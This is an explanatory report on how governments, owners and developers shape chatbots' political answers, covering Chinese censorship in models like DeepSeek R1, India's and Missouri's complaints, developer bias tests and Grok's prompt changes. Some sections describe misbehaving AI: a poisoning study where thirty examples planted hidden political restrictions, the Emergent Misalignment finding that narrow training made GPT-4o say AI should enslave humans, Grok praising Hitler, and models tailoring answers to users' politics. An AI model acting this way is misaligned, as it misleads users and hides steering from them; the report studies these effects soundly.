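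When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference between China and elsewhere fell by about 42 percentage points. But deflections, such as directing users to official channels, made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English, so counting only outright refusals would make the Chinese versions look more open than they are.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found a similar shift over time. Across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25 per cent to zero, while answers moved closer to the party's account. This pattern fits developers trying to pass a test that penalises unnecessary refusals, but the study does not show that the test caused it. A single AI judge scored the answers for slant, and such judges found two to three times as much political evasion as human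 raters did.

### Model or filter

The studies by Pan and Xu and by Liu and colleagues mostly tested models through online services, where a refusal might come from the model or from a separate filter. There is good evidence of both. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service, and some prompts produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A language model answers in ordinary text, so that message almost certainly came from a filter.

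DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so people can run the model on a private computer without connecting to DeepSeek's filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the restrictions persisted in these local copies. They collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly but that three Western models did not flag as harmful. For 97 per cent of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and it explicitly refused the rest.

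When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 restricted its answers to 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. They had chosen the prompts because R1 restricted them in English, which partly explains the lower rates in the other languages. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, restricted only about 13 per cent of the same prompts, so R1 probably acquired much of its behaviour in later training and not just from censored Chinese text.

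Censored text still affects models, including American ones. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Neither model needed Chinese approval to acquire that tendency. A state that dominates what people write in a language can influence models trained on that language without contacting the developer.

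### Removing the restrictions abroad

Anyone with the weights can train a model further. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 restricted topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found no sign of the original restrictions in its answers to their 10,000 prompts, and the model kept R1's reasoning ability. But some of its answers were inaccurate, such as one describing the democracy activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

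Restrictions can also disappear when developers use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a process called distillation. DeepSeek's six distilled versions of R1 restricted at most 0.3 per cent of the prompts. CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a model from the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, and reported a similar result in July 2026. V4 Flash's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model's was that the evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese systems.

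One plausible explanation is that distillation passes on what the training examples contain, and examples chosen to teach mathematics or finance contain little about Taiwan. Naseh and colleagues tested the opposite case by adding restricted answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples. Thirty such answers were enough to make the trained model restrict its responses to 95.5 per cent of new questions about Taiwan, and the effect spread to other sensitive subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. A developer anywhere could therefore add a political restriction with few examples, and customers who use the model for coding might never notice.

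Frank tried a different method, suppressing the internal signal that marks a question as politically sensitive. Three of four models then gave accurate answers, which suggests that they already contained the facts. The fourth often described the wrong historical event. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is right to conclude from the work on R1 that such restrictions are not a separate layer that can simply be removed, but are not permanent either. Most users never retrain a model, though, so a business that downloads a Chinese model and builds a product on it will probably pass on whatever restrictions remain, at least on subjects it doesn't think to test.

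### China's reasons and the comparison with the United States

In Digital Policy Alert's translation, the stated aims of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. Much of the technical standard serves these aims through rules that other governments would recognise, such as those on personal data, children and discrimination. The aims don't explain why a chatbot should refuse to help with a lawful petition in Shanghai when it would help with the same petition in a Canadian city.

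No American law requires a public chatbot to adopt official values. Trump's order on "woke AI" covers what agencies buy, and a developer can decline to sell to them. American companies can also challenge officials in court, as ABC and Anthropic did with some success. China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but its courts don't strike down regulations for violating it, so a developer that disagrees with the CAC has little choice but to comply or withdraw its product.

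China publishes its list of risks and its pass marks, while the White House has not published its framework for releasing new models. But the Chinese standard still leaves developers to write the test questions and decide which answers would harm the national image, and a company unsure of the limit will tend to make its chatbot refuse too many questions.

The refusal rates in Chinese models reflect a written duty, compulsory filing, repeated audits and decades of censored text, so they can't predict what a phone call from an American official would achieve. An American official who disliked a public chatbot's account of a president would have no rule like article 4 to invoke, and would have to rely on a threat or a private request. The technical findings apply more readily to the United States, since post-training works the same way in both countries.

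## Official pressure over particular chatbot answers

Chinese regulators test how a chatbot handles political questions before the public can use it. Officials in India and the US state of Missouri objected to answers that chatbots had already given. Google said it had dealt with the Indian complaint within a day. In Missouri, most of the companies made no public reply, and no lawsuit appears to have followed. House Republicans have also accused the Biden administration of pressing developers over bias, though that accusation is more about general policy than any one answer.

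### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024 a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the South China Morning Post's *Google AI tool's answer India's PM Modi over fascist question sparks outrage*. The journalist's screenshots showed that Gemini did not give similar answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complaint of unequal treatment is fair if a chatbot is direct about one leader and evasive about two others. But chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a few screenshots are weak evidence of a consistent bias.

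On Friday 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer broke India's 2021 internet rules and its criminal law. Lawyers and campaigners interviewed for Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* couldn't see how it broke the rules. The rule Chandrasekhar cited covers intermediaries, services that carry other people's content, whereas Gemini composes its own answers. Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that the rules don't mention bias. Chandrasekhar had made the same claim three months earlier, after Gemini's predecessor called a pro-government website biased and unreliable.

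Google responded the next day, saying it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics, according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Not Always Reliable In Responding To Prompts*. Google did not say what it had changed. Retraining a large model takes longer than a day, so the fix was probably a filter or a new line in the system prompt. Chandrasekhar later said that Google had also apologised in reply to a government notice, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query*.

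No court or regulator had ruled on the answer by then, and Google had no pending approval that would explain its quick response. But India is one of Google's largest markets, and the same ministry oversees the rules for YouTube. Google also had its own reason to act fast, since it had paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people that same week after widespread mockery.

On 12 March Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers to election questions in India. It had announced in December 2023 a similar policy for the American election, so the minister's complaint can't be the whole explanation. Such a restriction also affects far more than the disputed answer, since a voter who asks a neutral question about a party's manifesto may get no reply.

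### A permission rule that lasted two weeks

On 1 March 2024, days after the complaint and weeks before a general election, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Read literally, this covered every chatbot, since all of them make mistakes. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's new AI advisory* (2024), platforms also had to warn users that answers might be wrong, make sure their systems did not permit bias or threaten "the integrity of the electoral process", and report back within 15 days.

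The advisory's legal force was doubtful. The ministry based it on the 2021 rules, which don't explicitly cover AI models, and no rule penalised platforms for ignoring an advisory. Companies could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). Chandrasekhar then said that the permission requirement was aimed at "significant platforms" and that startups were exempt, although the text made no such distinction.

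The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, presumably because of industry concerns, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Companies could now offer an unreliable model without permission if they warned users about its output. Mondaq's *Revised MeitY advisory on deployment of AI models* adds that the ministry eased the reporting requirement. The ministry kept the passage on bias and elections.

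*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) presents the withdrawal of the permission rule as a sign of the government's agility. That is generous, since the ministry would probably not have needed to reverse itself if it had consulted companies first. The whole industry had a reason to object to the rule, but no comparable group had a reason to defend Gemini's answer about Modi, and Google had little to gain by restoring it.

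The government's choice of target also makes it doubtful that reliability was the main concern. Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched in the same period, gave many inaccurate and invented answers, but the Internet Governance Project notes that it attracted much less attention than Gemini.

### India's position since then

India does not currently require permission to release an AI model. In December 2025 the government told parliament that existing laws and regulators could handle AI and that it saw no need yet for one law covering AI, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Rules that took effect in February 2026 require labels on AI-generated media such as deepfakes. Mondaq's *Decoding the Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment* explains that these rules don't cover text-only answers, which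 remain subject to general duties on unlawful content.

In March 2026 the ministry proposed a rule that would give its advisories the force they lacked in 2024. Platforms that disobeyed an advisory would risk losing safe harbour, their legal protection from liability for what users post. An official said in August that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Human Rights Watch objects in *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) that platforms would have to follow many kinds of executive document to keep their protection, whereas previously only a court order or formal government notification could require them to act.

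It is unclear how much this would affect chatbots. A minister told parliament in July 2026 that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on what it does, the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That leaves open the question lawyers raised about Gemini two years earlier. If Gemini's answers are Google's own content, Google has no safe harbour to lose for them. However, YouTube relies on safe harbour, and Google might not want to risk a dispute over one service spreading to another.

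The government has since changed its mind about legislation. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in June 2026 that India needed a law specifically for AI, and in October that the risks had crossed a threshold (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). He promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but it was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

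Officials can still ask a company to delay a launch. After WhatsApp announced a usernames feature in June 2026, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to regulatory action. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that the ministry also asked WhatsApp to hold back the Indian launch until a consultation was over. The stated concern was cybercrime, but a ministry that disliked a new chatbot's answers could make the same kind of request, with or without a licensing law.

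### Missouri's demand letters

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about chatbots' rankings of presidents. He argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral, so a slanted answer could break the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which covers deceptive business practices. He also raised the possibility that they could lose the federal safe harbour for platforms that host other people's content, although an attorney general can't remove that protection himself.

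The theory is partly sound, since a company that promised neutrality while secretly instructing its chatbot to put one politician last would be misleading its customers. But Bailey's evidence of deception was mainly the ranking itself, and a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, because people can weigh the same facts differently without deceiving anyone. Bailey considered Trump's support for Israel decisive. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that the chatbots cited Trump's use of the word "shylock", an antisemitic slur, and his association with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

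Bailey demanded that the companies explain whether they taught their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, and that they hand over all internal records of how they selected, curated or censored inputs. He also wanted documents explaining why the chatbots appeared to deliberately rank Trump low, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Developers choose and filter text throughout training, so the demand could cover almost all their records about building a model.

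His case also contained a basic error. The press release accuses four chatbots of giving "deeply misleading answers" but says only three ranked Trump last, leaving out Microsoft's Copilot. The letters relied on a test of six chatbots by the Media Research Center, the conservative group whose count of negative television coverage had featured in the CBS merger. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025) reported that one of the six refused to answer. Microsoft therefore seems to have received a demand over a ranking its chatbot never produced.

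The test also included Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, but Bailey did not write to xAI. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that Grok had just been calling itself "MechaHitler". An official mainly worried about chatbots and antisemitism would have had good reason to start with xAI.

Two First Amendment scholars told Platformer that the companies would be on firm legal ground if they resisted. Genevieve Lakier said Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to use it to change how chatbots rank a president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". Kazaryan and Haek of the Future of Free Speech, a free-expression group, noted that Bailey's name was listed first on the complaint in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*, which accused federal officials of the same kind of informal pressure.

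### The cost of responding

The four companies weren't waiting for anything Bailey controlled, so he couldn't pressure them just by delaying, as an official reviewing a merger can. If a company ignores an investigator's letter, the investigator usually has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Missouri had reason to be wary of going to court after a federal court blocked its demand for Media Matters' records.

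If an investigation demands a million documents and lawyers charge $2 to review each one, the company spends $2 million before any judge considers whether the ranking was deceptive. The documents may also contain embarrassing remarks by employees. Douek told Platformer that officials can use such material to shame companies and demand policy changes, so officials may achieve their purpose with a letter even if the legal claim behind it would fail.

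By comparison, adding a system prompt line against ranking presidents takes almost no effort. It would remove the answer that attracted attention, though a demand for past records would still stand. Companies are therefore strongly tempted to make a narrow fix even when no approval is at stake.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked about the letters. Platformer saw this as part of a wider habit of quietly appeasing Republican officials. That may be right, but lawyers also routinely advise clients not to comment on a live legal demand. Silence let the companies avoid a public fight or concession, but it also left users unable to tell whether the companies had ignored Bailey, handed over records or changed their chatbots. Bailey has since left office, and the press release is archived on his successor's website with no outcome reported.

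### The charge against the Biden administration

In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. They said officials had pressed developers to advance equity and reduce biased output.

The Biden administration openly encouraged AI developers to work on bias. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Biden's executive order on AI that October made advancing equity one of its aims. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, which gave them some reason to stay on good terms with officials.

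This evidence supports the claim that officials wanted developers to take bias seriously, but it falls well short of showing a campaign of censorship. "Bias" can refer to a hiring tool that marks down women's applications as well as to a chatbot's politics, and a promise to do research doesn't specify how a model should answer a question. To support the stronger claim, the committee would need evidence that officials used threats or promises to get a developer to suppress lawful speech.

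Three months later, the committee was still looking for such evidence, on which the report's conclusion depended. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation. According to Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he wanted to establish "how and to what extent" officials had coerced or colluded with them.

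Officials often apply this kind of pressure in private, so the missing documents don't clear the Biden administration. Emails in Missouri's social media lawsuit showed federal officials complaining to platforms about particular posts. A similar email about a chatbot's answer, followed by a change to the model, would be much better evidence than a public commitment to research. If general encouragement to reduce bias counts as pressure on speech, Trump's order on "woke AI" is a stronger example, because it makes ideological neutrality a condition of selling language models to the government.

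## What developers have changed in their models

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in 2025 that they were working to make their models more politically balanced. Independent tests have found a small shift to the right in some American models. But part of that shift came before Donald Trump returned to office, and no public evidence shows that an official's demand caused any of it. The best-documented political changes are in Grok, where the pressure came from the company's owner.

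### The developers' own tests

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics and blamed the kind of text available on the internet (Gizmodo's *Meta says its latest AI model is less woke*). Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on such topics, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3.3, and Meta said the new model's political lean was comparable to Grok's (EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*). Experts cited in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought Meta was catering to the political right more than pursuing neutrality. Axios also noted that Llama had already given the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models in an earlier comparison.

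OpenAI published a much more detailed test that October, in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics and worded them from five political positions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One question about immigration complains of "racist border militarization", while another says "our country is being invaded". The model may match the user's tone, but its facts and its coverage of each side should stay the same. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

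- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than OpenAI's older models. The most biased of the older models, o3, scored 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. Strongly worded liberal questions distorted the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. An OpenAI model graded the answers using OpenAI's rubric, so the improvement is measured against the company's own idea of balance.

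OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, up to 2 per cent of those could be biased without exceeding OpenAI's figure.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides and compares the answers. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's gets a low score. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

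Llama 4 also refused 9 per cent of Anthropic's requests, the most of any model tested, although Meta had reported less than 2 per cent. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic asked for persuasive essays, stories and jokes as well as answers to questions, and a model may discuss abortion readily but decline to write propaganda about it. The results also depend on the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, the two graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that didn't do what the user had asked (Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*).

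In their posts, OpenAI said it wanted users to trust ChatGPT, and Anthropic said it wanted to respect users' independence. Neither post mentions Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" or any other government rule. Fortune (2025) nevertheless placed Anthropic's post in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and has reported on political bias with each model since February 2025. Its latest change, in November, added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt.

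More recent Anthropic publications describe the same approach. *Election safeguards update*, published before the 2026 midterm elections, said that Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, a principle in Claude's constitution, and reinforces this with the system prompt. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic said the model performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, across a group of evaluations that included bias.

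### Why the tests disagree

Many studies give a model a political questionnaire written for people and make it agree or disagree with each statement. One such test, Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, requires the model to take a definite stance and "not hedge, equivocate, or claim neutrality". This makes models easy to compare, but it stops them from describing both sides, as a chatbot often would in ordinary conversation. Röttger and colleagues had earlier found that models' positions change when they can answer freely.

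Results also depend on which questions are asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Smartvote, a Swiss policy questionnaire, and on real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens on the questionnaire, but most with two centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. A model may endorse a general principle, such as protecting the environment, and still reject a particular tax after reading the arguments against it.

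Refusals cause a different problem, because a model's measured lean depends on how they are counted. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about abortion and gives strongly anti-abortion answers to the other ten, which score 0 on a scale from 0 (ban it) to 10 (allow it). Counting each refusal as a neutral 5 gives an average of 4.5, which looks centrist. Leaving out the refusals gives an average of 0. Counting only the refusals shows that the model is cautious but not which way it leans.

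For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which each simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking a question. On abortion, Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. GPT nearly always answered, giving strongly liberal users very liberal answers and strongly conservative users moderate ones. Averages that count refusals as neutral would make Gemma and Claude look alike, although of the two only Claude treated users differently according to their politics.

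Timoneda counted any answer that took no position as a refusal, even if it explained the debate at length. Anthropic's test counts a refusal only when the model declines to help. The same version of Claude can therefore have a refusal rate of 92 per cent in Timoneda's study and 3 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test.

Anthropic's test for even-handedness uses paired requests, so a model that writes equally good essays for and against a border wall will score well, even if it rates the wall poorly when asked to judge the policy. An official who wanted kinder judgements of the president's record could therefore be dissatisfied with a model that passed the test easily.

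### Changes between versions

Researchers have to put the same questions to successive versions of a model to find out whether political pressure has changed it. *“Turning right”?* (2025) did this with ChatGPT in more than 3,000 runs of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. All versions fell on the libertarian left, but newer ones were significantly further right. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* names the versions, and their labels show that OpenAI made them in June and November 2023, so the shift happened more than a year before Trump's second term.

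Later studies have found movement in the same direction. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues compared models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and found the newer ones less left-leaning, though still biased. *Changing Tunes* put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged, possibly because developers were training models to avoid taking sides or because the newer models were better at recognising disputed questions.

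The drift has not removed the left lean that many tests find. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which has models act out political scenarios, scored seven of eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged about -8, which was not significantly different from zero.

The models also still rate Trump's actions poorly. In September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral to score 40 presidential actions from -5 to +5 by their long-term effect on the United States (*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, 2026). The average scores were +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, -0.67 for Trump's in his first term and -2.95 for Trump's in his second. All five configurations ranked the administrations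 in that order.

These scores don't show that the models are biased, since no one knows the correct score and Claude Opus 5 helped Vasilyev choose the actions. Without a similar test from 2024, the scores also can't show whether the models have softened. But if officials had been pressing Google and Anthropic for flattering verdicts on the president, they had achieved very little by October 2026. Vasilyev did not test OpenAI's or xAI's models.

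Even frequent testing often can't identify what changed. Vasilyev found three changes in the services during the month that affected the judgements but showed users little or no sign of them. In one case, Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which tested twelve models almost daily, found abrupt shifts that matched no known update. It left open whether updates, new guardrails or outside events explained changes over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that nobody can go back and ask last year's chatbot a question that researchers forgot to save.

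### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk has repeatedly complained that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, was too "woke". Its system prompt changed several times in 2025, and xAI published many of the changes, so outsiders can compare the instructions with the results. The table draws on Czopek's (2025) timeline for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, on xAI's statements, and on *New York Times* tests summarised in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

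| Date in 2025 | Instruction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Grok stopped naming Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation; xAI reversed the change after users found it |
| 14 May | Give a particular answer on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes |
| About 6 July | Assume that opinions from the media are biased; don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims that have good support | Grok said the left was associated with more political violence since 2016, a question it had earlier declined to answer |
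| 7 July | Old lines return by mistake, telling Grok to match the tone of a post and not fear giving offence | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" |
| 11 July | Don't blindly trust mainstream media | Grok said there were only two genders; three days earlier it had said there were "potentially infinite" genders |
| 15 July | Don't base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok | xAI meant this to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions |

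xAI blamed the February change on an employee acting alone. It called the one in May an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and promised to publish its prompts and review future edits.

The *New York Times* put 41 questions from a University of Chicago survey to Grok under its successive prompts. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of them had moved right, especially on government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant. The leftward shifts also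 show that steering a model by prompt is imprecise, since Musk presumably did not want Grok to become more liberal on abortion.

The antisemitic posts are harder to explain. xAI said a software update had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to reply "just like a human", and that these led Grok to copy extremist posts it was replying to (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025)). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had suspected the newer lines about biased media and political incorrectness. He later noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend, was not in the prompts the company had published. He also quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a system prompt update alone. A few lines about tone would probably not make most chatbots praise Hitler, so Grok's training may have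 contributed too.

Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, although its prompt didn't tell it to. It didn't do this for a question about the best type of mango (The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*). Willison's explanation is that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. A developer under political pressure might unintentionally get a similar result if its model learned from news reports which opinions the company was expected to hold.

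The next year, Grok changed in a less visible way. Timoneda tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same abortion script. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives on the scale from 0 to 10. Grok 4.3 still moved its answers towards conservative users' views but no longer towards those of liberal users, who now got answers averaging between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so a standard bias score would not have shown most of the change. Timoneda notes that the shift fits Musk's public statements but that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it.

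### Side effects of narrow training

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In the best-known experiment, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure computer code without warning them. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

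The same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write each answer, not just how to write bad code. The effects of political training could spread in a similar way. If a developer trained a model to praise one president against the evidence, the model might learn to please powerful people and start flattering chief executives and foreign leaders as well. Examples that describe evidence fairly and leave out the model's opinion would be less likely to have this effect.

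Research on political content gives some direct support to this concern. When Naseh and colleagues added the Taiwan examples to a model's training, the model also became evasive on other subjects sensitive to Beijing, though the effect was more limited than in the insecure-code experiment.

The training method also affects how much a model's stances change. *Value Drifts* (2025) compared three common ways of training a model on preferred answers. When researchers trained a model towards opposing stances, the weight of opposition in its answers about abortion rose by 0.68 with the first method, 0.35 with the second and 0.07 with the third, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On family values, the increases were 0.10, 0.25 and 0.02 respectively. A developer that promised an official a modest change on one subject could therefore get a much larger or smaller one, and a different amount of change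 on related subjects.

These results don't all apply to commercial chatbots. Betley and colleagues trained their model only on insecure code, whereas a company would mix a few political examples with much more other material and test the model before release. The insecure code examples also involved deceiving users, which most political instructions don't require. An instruction not to rank presidents would probably have few side effects, especially in a system prompt. But Grok's replies about baseball show that a badly written prompt can affect unrelated answers while it is in use.

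A model's political positions can shift during a conversation without retraining or new instructions. Grok 4 changed its position on more than a quarter of political questions after reading conservative texts, according to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026). Researchers comparing two versions of a model therefore have to start each test in a new conversation, or they may mistake the effect of earlier reading for a change by the developer.

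### Political answers and safety refusals

A model's refusal to discuss abortion serves a different purpose from its refusal to help with a cyberattack, and developers can change either one separately. In its test, OpenAI counts an unjustified political refusal as a form of bias. Anthropic reports political even-handedness separately from responses to harmful requests in its system cards. In the *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), xAI says it trains the model to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". Meta reduced Llama's refusals on debated topics from 7 per cent to under 2, which does not imply that Llama became more willing to help build a weapon.

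The evidence that official pressure has affected models' safety refusals is much stronger than the evidence that it has affected their political answers. The clearest example is the cybersecurity filter that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned. No comparable change to a model's political answers is known.

An instruction about political tone can weaken safety behaviour. xAI said that instructions telling Grok to be engaging and match other posts led it to ignore its "core values" in some cases and repeat hate speech it should have refused to produce. A developer that relaxed its chatbot's tone to satisfy an official could accidentally cause the same problem.

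### What caused the changes

Developers had commercial reasons to reduce a left lean even if no official had complained. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study which found that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that users trusted the models more when prompts made them more neutral. OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. If user demand was the main cause of the changes, internal records should show companies testing versions on users and keeping the ones users preferred. Models should also have changed on subjects that users care about but officials never mention.

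If developers were aiming for accuracy, answers would improve mainly on questions with a checkable answer, and would move left on some and right on others. Much of the published work is about tone and balance instead, so the aim of accuracy can explain only part of it, and it explains Grok's behaviour poorly. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok gave answers close to the scientific consensus on climate change when it had no information about the user, but supported the sceptical view in about a quarter of its answers to climate sceptics.

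The opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, best explain the changes to Grok's prompts in 2025, rather than pressure from officials. In June he publicly objected to Grok's answer about political violence and promised a fix, and by July the answer had reversed. But his politics overlapped with the administration's on many subjects, so the direction of a change at xAI isn't enough to tell whether he was acting on his own views or trying to please the government.

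Anticipatory compliance is most plausible at Meta. The company released Llama 4 in April, less than three months after Trump took office, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was courting the administration. The Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta went to trial later that month. Meta also described the bias it wanted to fix as left-leaning, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic said bias could run in either direction. But Meta had probably started training the model well before April, and it had the same commercial reasons as its rivals to make such changes.

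Political pressure may better explain why OpenAI and Anthropic publicized their work on political balance than how they trained their models. Both companies were already doing this work, but a published score became more useful after July 2025, when federal agencies were ordered to buy only neutral models. In December the White House budget office told agencies they could ask suppliers for bias tests that use matched political prompts. Anthropic had published a test of this kind a month earlier. A company could release such results to reassure federal buyers without changing its model's answers.

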